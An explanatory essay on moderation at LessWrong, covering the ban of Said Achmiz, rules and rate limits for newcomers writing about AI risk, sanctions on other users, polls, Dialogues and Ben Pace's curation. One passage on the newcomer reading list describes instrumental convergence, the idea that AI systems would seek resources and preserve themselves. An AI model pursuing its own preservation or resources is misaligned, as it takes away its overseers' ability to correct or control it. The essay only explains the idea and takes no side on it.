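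Pace objected to passive aggression. A reader can recognise open aggression from the comment alone, but needs context to recognise the passive kind. In Pace's example, Alice doesn't invite Bob to a party, and Bob stops answering her texts, which he used to answer the same day. No single unanswered text is hostile, but together they look like retaliation. Pace thought this was an effective way to retaliate because nobody can rule out that Bob is just tired.

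Pace thought Achmiz did something similar. Davis quotes Pace as saying that Achmiz held "extreme disdain and disrespect for interlocutors" while being committed to never saying so. Pace also disliked the idea that any commenter could demand answers from authors and put the authors' status at risk. Davis replies that status is just what other people believe about you, so it is always at risk. But Pace had already accepted that good criticism lowers people's status. His complaint makes more sense if it is about authors losing status for not replying, whether or not the question deserved a reply.

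Davis thinks Achmiz was simply being polite. If Achmiz suspects that an author has no examples, he can ask for some or accuse the author of bluffing, and asking is kinder and fairer because the author may well have them. This is a good defence of "Examples?" but a poor one of "Hm." A commenter on Davis's essay suggested that Achmiz could instead have asked Hoffman whether the argument fails once we notice that the stories are fiction, and added "What am I missing?" Pace's standard therefore does not have to weaken criticism, because the objection would have been just as strong if Achmiz had stated it and acknowledged that he might have misread Hoffman.

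### The case against the ban

Davis mainly argues that the ban contradicts values Habryka says he holds. In the announcement, Habryka agreed that people don't own their reputations and that others may judge them openly, yet he banned a man largely for how that man's judgements affected authors. Davis argues that LessWrong can only force people to improve their arguments if commenters point out every error, including ones the author thinks unimportant.

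Vaniver, who now sits on Lightcone's board, replied that he had never set out to refute the founding values. He thought Davis and Achmiz were giving no weight to some harms. He gave the example of the Royal Society, the scientific society founded in 17th-century England, whose members took care not to hurt one another's feelings so that people would keep attending and supplying data. Davis answered that the Society's motto was to take nobody's word for anything, and that a forum should teach people to cope with criticism. Vaniver's reply shows that a forum devoted to truth can have rules about manners, but not that Achmiz did LessWrong more harm than good.

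Whether the ban punishes rigour depends on what Achmiz was correcting. Another commenter distinguished correcting real but minor errors, such as a sum in a proof that starts from 0 instead of 1, from deliberately failing to understand ordinary speech. If Alice says she needs to fill her car with gas, it doesn't help to tell her that she means the tank. The commenter put Achmiz's "Hm." closer to the gas example. Davis fears that authors will call any unwelcome correction such a quibble, and would rather let readers decide by voting. Habryka answers that only a few people vote deep in a long thread.

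The evidence that Achmiz put authors off posting is weaker than Habryka made it sound. Habryka wrote that many top authors had cited Achmiz as a top reason for not posting or commenting, and he had earlier named Scott Alexander and Jacob Falkovich among them. When Davis asked Alexander, Alexander said he had no direct opinion of Achmiz and couldn't remember dealing with him. Falkovich had written in 2018 that his negative impression became positive once he learned that Achmiz was disagreeable on purpose. Habryka said he remembered discussing Achmiz with both of them, and Alexander later told Davis that he basically trusted Habryka about this.

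Achmiz, in turn, overstated his case when he said there were no true examples, since Sabien had kept an essay off LessWrong because of him. In 2023 Arnold also recalled complaints from seven established users outside the team, one of whom had named Achmiz as the reason they left. Habryka says he would have banned Achmiz even without complaints, based on what he had seen himself. Davis answers that if Achmiz's comments really threatened the site, one would expect authors to complain, so doubtful reports of complaints weaken the case for banning him.

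Davis also argues that author bans were enough. Eight users had already banned Achmiz from their posts, and others could have done the same. Habryka replies that Achmiz and his supporters discouraged such bans by attacking the users who imposed them. Davis looked through the comments Achmiz wrote after being banned and found that most had a practical purpose, such as telling readers that he could no longer reply. He also defends Achmiz's right to use his own page to criticise a ban.

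Anna Salamon, who used to run the Center for Applied Rationality, took a position between the two. She said Achmiz had clearly improved the site for her, and in the moderators' place she would have told people to use downvotes and author bans. But she supported the moderators' right to decide and thought they probably knew more than she did. She could imagine authors wasting a lot of time on Achmiz before realising that they should ban him. As one solution, she suggested banning him from everyone's posts by default and letting authors invite him back. The moderators had not tried this, so it is hard to fully accept Habryka's claim that a site ban was the best option left.

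Hoffman also opposed the ban, although his thread was where Pace had issued the 2018 warning. He found Achmiz annoying and rude, and saw little of value even in a selection of Achmiz's best comments. But he said the ban confirmed "a policy of unprincipled and unbounded submission to threats" by people whose feelings are supposed to matter.

Habryka denies that he banned Achmiz for hurting people's feelings. He told Davis in 2025 that LessWrong has no rule against expressing negative judgements and that the trouble with Achmiz was passive aggression. But when Davis wrote the next month that moderators should not pander to "pathetic cry-bullying", Habryka warned him that such remarks could get him banned in other threads. Davis concludes that hostility is forbidden whether it is open or hidden, and that its target is what matters. This goes too far, because a moderator can allow harsh criticism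 of an argument and still forbid insults to a whole group of authors. But Habryka declined to say which forms of open aggression were allowed when Davis asked, so someone who takes Pace's advice and states their disdain openly still can't tell how much the moderators will accept.

Davis's last complaint is about how the moderators handled dissent after the ban. A user, Sting, asked in a separate post which top authors Achmiz had driven away. Habryka unlisted the post and moved the question to a comment under his announcement. He said he had spent over 60 hours on that announcement to avoid arguing the case again in many places. Davis searched 80 unlisted posts and found no comparable case. The moderators left Davis's own essay up, and Vaniver debated it with him at length. That is evidence against a general policy of hiding criticism, but it doesn't explain why Sting's question couldn't remain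 a separate post.

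## How arguments about AI risk are handled

Achmiz had been a regular for years before Habryka banned him. In spring 2023 the team had a different problem, which was that many new users were joining the site. Arnold wrote in *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* that they seemed to come because they were interested in AI, not because they accepted any particular standards of discussion. The trend had been building for a few years but had become much more extreme within a few months.

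### Rules for newcomers

Arnold announced that users would need a minimum karma, somewhere between 1 and 10 points, to vote, and that the site would hide new users' comments until a moderator approved them. According to LessWrong's index of moderation posts, Ruby and Arnold were also responsible for the public page for rejected submissions. A moderator had promised something like it in a draft explanation for rejected users. Pace did not announce any of these rules.

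Arnold also wrote that LessWrong treats some questions as more "settled" than the rest of the internet does, so that people can move on to harder ones. In the comments, a moderator listed what newcomers writing about AI should already know. The list included the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal. It also included instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would pursue many of the same intermediate goals, such as gaining resources and preserving themselves. The moderator also recommended Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect catastrophe, and a response to it by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano.

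The moderator thought anyone whose first attempt fell short should read for about 16 hours, spend about four more on a question they couldn't yet answer, and then write up the result. The moderator was happy to lose people who seemed confused and wouldn't do this much work.

Some proposals came up so often that the moderator drafted standard replies. One was to build an AI that does nothing, which the moderator called "a very expensive rock" because other people would still build AIs that do things. Another was to give the AI a helpful-sounding instruction in plain English, which skips the problem of getting it to do what the instruction means. But the moderator wasn't sure the second point was settled, because another researcher seemed to disagree with Habryka about something similar. A newcomer could therefore get a stock answer on a point that well-informed users still disputed.

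Other newcomers arrived after Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* magazine and called the site's users doomsday cultists. The moderator thought this was a reasonable first reaction to an extreme claim, but said too many people had already posted it. To take part, these newcomers would have to address particular arguments, and the moderator would be excited if someone disproved one. The moderator didn't strongly disagree with posts arguing that alignment is doomed, but found most of them badly argued.

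The higher standard therefore applied to pessimists too. It is still a greater burden on sceptics, because someone who thinks the whole subject rests on a mistake has to spend 20 hours on arguments that seem baseless to them. One commenter asked the team to make clear that it objected only to repeating old arguments, such as "we can just unplug it", and that anyone could still challenge basic assumptions. The draft explanation for rejected users already described criticising the reasons people hold a common view as one of the best ways to disagree.

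The team later automated some of these limits. In August 2026, *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong* still described a cap of three comments a day and two posts a week for users with very little karma. Users with negative total karma can write one comment a day and one post every two weeks. One downvote can be enough to trigger the stricter limit, and the post acknowledges that this will sometimes be unfair to newcomers.

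Moderators also handle text written by AI. Under LessWrong's 2025 policy, people who write with AI must add significant value of their own and vouch for everything in the text. The policy suggests spending at least a minute on every 50 words. A team member has since said that screening new users is much more demanding now that chatbots direct people to post on LessWrong.

### The Monroe and Cannell sanctions

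Moderators announced two more sanctions in the comments under Pace's abandoned list of warnings and bans. One was against Gerald Monroe, a frequent commenter who wanted people to build powerful AI as fast as possible. On the EA Forum, Monroe argued that the winner of the race might own the planet, and that people could use reliable AI models to destroy dangerous ones.

In April 2023 the moderators limited Monroe to one contribution a day. They told him that most people weren't finding his comments helpful enough. He had written nearly 900 comments and had a total karma of just under 1,000, little more than one point per comment. Ruby added that some of Monroe's criticisms of the *TIME* article failed to reason in probabilities. Ruby thought that a critic who says a disaster might not happen also has to say how likely it is and why other people's estimates are wrong.

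Some months later a moderator (Arnold, by Monroe's account) limited him to one comment and one post a week for three months. The moderator said no single comment deserved a ban, but the automatic system had flagged Monroe several times, two users outside the team had complained, and the team thought he generally made discussions worse. They wanted him to try harder to understand other people and to stop making false claims about what they believed. He could still comment freely on his own posts, and other authors could exempt him from the limit on their posts.

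At least one of the moderators' complaints was therefore about AI, but the reasons they gave were about how Monroe argued. Monroe said they had punished him without warning and had not given him examples when he asked. Habryka replied by posting the messages from 2023, which show that the team had told Monroe his comments weren't good enough. But one of them also included the line "the rate limit is your warning", so Monroe was right that the first penalty came without an earlier warning. Apart from Ruby's point about probabilities, the messages gave Monroe little he could have used to improve.

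The other sanction was a warning to Jacob Cannell for mass downvoting. He had downvoted about 40 posts and comments by another user, TekhneMakre, within one or two hours. The median gap between votes was eight seconds, and the votes roughly followed the order of TekhneMakre's profile, so he can't have read the items first. Moderators reversed the votes and said a repeat would probably lead to a ban of several months. They didn't mention AI or any argument between the two users. This case needed much less judgement than Monroe's, because the timing of the votes was enough to show what Cannell had done.

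### The disagreement poll

Pace's own work on AI arguments was mostly for people already on the site. In late 2023 he posted "Vote on Interesting Disagreements", now titled *Poll For Topics of Discussion and Disagreement*. Anyone could add a claim. Users upvoted the claims they wanted to read about and separately marked whether they agreed, so that Pace could find questions that many users were interested in and disagreed about.

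Some of the claims went against common views on LessWrong. One was that language models trained in the current way would carry almost no risk of catastrophic instrumental convergence, even with 1,000 times more computing power. Another was that the arguments for catastrophe depend on assumptions that are too strong. Users also voted on whether it is wrong to protest against AI companies, and whether at least one of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind had done more good than harm. A newcomer who posted some of these claims without much argument might have had the post rejected, but here each claim needed only a sentence.

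Many voters disagreed with the claim that AI is very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe without killing everyone. One commenter took this to mean that many people think an inescapable dystopia is fairly likely, and asked them to explain. But a voter could also have disagreed because they think the outcome is unlikely, rather than very unlikely.

Another user strongly supported the poll despite feeling increasingly alienated by LessWrong's culture. They wanted Pace to collect all the claims before voting began, because early entries got more attention. They also wanted the site to hide votes from each user until that user had voted, because they found it hard to ignore how particular people had voted. If others had the same difficulty, the results would overstate how much users agreed.

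### Dialogues

In October 2023, Pace announced that anyone could create a Dialogue, in which a few invited people write to each other and publish the exchange. He hoped it would get people to explain their views in depth, since it is easier to explain something to a particular person than to whoever reads a post. Participants can see one another's drafts in real time, so they can start answering before the other person has finished, as in a spoken conversation, but they should let that person publish first.

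Habryka offered to use a Dialogue to go slowly through the basic case for AI risk, without relying much on existing explanations. So established users could discuss again a question that newcomers had to read up on. But a Dialogue needs a willing partner, and someone the moderators have just turned away is less likely to find one.

Pace and several colleagues then tried to make partners easier to find. Another team member led this work and described it in *New LessWrong feature* (2023). Users could privately tick the people they wanted to talk to, and the site notified both people only if they had ticked each other. It then suggested topics, mostly from Pace's poll.

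One user said they would never message their best matches, who all knew so much more than they did, for fear of distracting them from alignment research. Another objected that the system notified people without saying who was interested in them. The developer was willing to consider giving users hints about who had ticked them, as long as the hints left enough doubt. A critic raised privacy concerns, citing research in which people were identified from supposedly anonymous data, and wanted the team to use only data that was public or that users had agreed to share. The developer answered that the information was not very sensitive and that a small team had more urgent work.

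Users also complained about the format. A Dialogue is a single chain of messages, so when one person makes three points, the other has to answer them all at once or drop some. Several users wanted conversations that could branch. One user thought Dialogues earned too little karma for the effort. Another replied that their own Dialogues had taken much less time than their posts. The first user found that those Dialogues had more karma than the ones they had seen before, and changed their mind.

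The EA Forum adopted Dialogues in November 2023 for a week of debates about charitable donations. On LessWrong, Dialogues seem to have become less prominent. At launch, the button for starting one was in the site's main menu, but by March 2024 users had to go to another person's profile to find it, and later to a separate Dialogues page.

### What Pace curates

Pace also curates posts about AI. In 2025 he curated *A Bear Case* (2025), in which Thane Ruthenis predicted that no known way of improving AI would be enough to reach artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities). In his curation notice, Pace called it one of the best cases for slow progress he had read. He thought it less timeless than most curated posts, but he wanted more detailed predictions about such a fast-moving field recorded on the site. He expected this one to be interesting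 to reread in two years.

This is good evidence that Pace will promote a forecast that many users disagree with. It is weaker evidence of how he treats people who doubt the danger, because Ruthenis disagreed with other users about how soon the catastrophe would come but still expected one. Ruthenis expected a breakthrough eventually, perhaps in the 2030s, and thought that by default everyone would die within a year of it. One commenter found that last claim extremely overconfident.

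The Alignment Forum's *All of Ben Pace's Comments + Replies* includes other curation notices. Pace curated one post for its examples of how training on human feedback changes a language model's behaviour. He curated another because it set out a clear technical problem whose answer could rule out many existing ideas or give researchers more reason for optimism. In both notices he valued what readers could learn from the post, whether or not it gave the right answer.

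His comments for the site's annual review, in which users vote on older posts, are more partisan. He gave +9 to a post for its arguments that humanity will "literally go extinct soon due to AI development", or suffer something similarly bad. He gave the same score to a discussion involving Yudkowsky, calling it some of his favourite recent writing on LessWrong, though he said he couldn't vouch for Yudkowsky's view being correct. He casts these votes as a user, and anyone can vote the other way, but his taste counts for more in curation, which is an editorial power.

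### Pace on the AI companies

Pace is openly hostile to the leading AI companies. In 2025 another user asked him to compare how much good or harm they do per dollar spent. Pace said his estimates were uncertain by orders of magnitude but all negative. He thought Anthropic did some good safety research but more damage than OpenAI, because it was the most effective at getting people who worry about extinction to "sell out, to endorse propaganda, silence themselves" and accept the pursuit of profit. Another user in the thread also thought Anthropic made things worse overall, but guessed that it did about three-quarters as much harm per dollar as an average AI company.

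Pace doesn't expect the companies to reform themselves. He argued that thousands of their employees earn millions of dollars and would regroup in another form if someone broke the companies up. He concluded that the pressure to stop must come at least partly from outside.

Earlier in the same discussion, Pace had said he stopped reading an essay after less than two sentences because he had already found "propaganda" in it. He used the word to mean a message that someone spreads aggressively because it is useful to them, whether or not it is true. He thought the essay's author had presented a convenient belief as a lesson from long experience, without evidence, and compared this to a president who has just started a war and says life has taught him that war is inevitable.

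The definition is clear, but it depends on the writer's motive, which a reader can seldom check. When Pace objected to the word "cult", he wanted critics to describe what a group had done. He did explain what was wrong with the essay, but only after he had used the label. A reader who gives up within two sentences also isn't following the site's advice to get curious about what the other person thinks.

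### Whether dissenters are at a disadvantage

In April 2024, Monroe was under a third restriction, and many other users were restricted too. He went through the list of them expecting to find that moderators had punished people for their views on AI. But he found "plenty" who shared the team's pessimism, and marked at least four that way. He dropped that explanation, though he still thought some of the most intelligent people on the list held mainstream views on AI.

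Monroe's search makes a crude purge of optimists unlikely, but it can't rule out a smaller bias, because he didn't know how many active users held each view. If pessimists outnumber optimists on the site, several pessimists would probably be on the list even if moderators were harder on optimists.

Habryka replied that he tries very hard not to build an echo chamber. Before restricting someone, he asks himself whether he is doing it because they disagree with him, and he thinks he ends up holding critics to a more lenient standard than allies. He wants users to complain if moderators punish someone for a conclusion they reached by sensible means. But he is comfortable restricting people for how they reason, for example if they mostly argue from authority or dislike expressing their beliefs as probabilities.

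This is a reasonable distinction, but methods and conclusions are often connected. Some people doubt forecasts of AI catastrophe because they think nobody can put a meaningful probability on something so unprecedented. Under Habryka's rule, a moderator could count that objection as poor reasoning. Ruby came close to doing this in a message to Monroe about the *TIME* article, although Monroe said he had given probabilities. One commenter told Habryka that people who are wrong in intelligent ways start valuable discussions even when they can't support their position well, and that LessWrong has too few of them.

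The 2024 restrictions came from an experimental rule that flagged users after about five downvotes from people with over 1,000 karma, on comments that already had a negative score. If established users downvote views they dislike, the rule sends more dissenters to the moderators. Habryka and another moderator, kave, reviewed each case and restricted about 60% of the flagged users. Kave said the rule didn't have "an amazing track record so far". One user, who came to LessWrong mainly for AI safety, complained that people often don't separate a comment's quality from whether they agree with it.

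Pace seems to have posted few moderator notices in AI threads in 2025 and 2026, so there is little direct evidence of how his opinions affect his moderation. Apart from his curation of *A Bear Case*, his admin comments in 2025 were mostly housekeeping. He told one author that a short post would work better in an open thread, and he folded a long passage into a collapsible section so readers wouldn't have to scroll past it.
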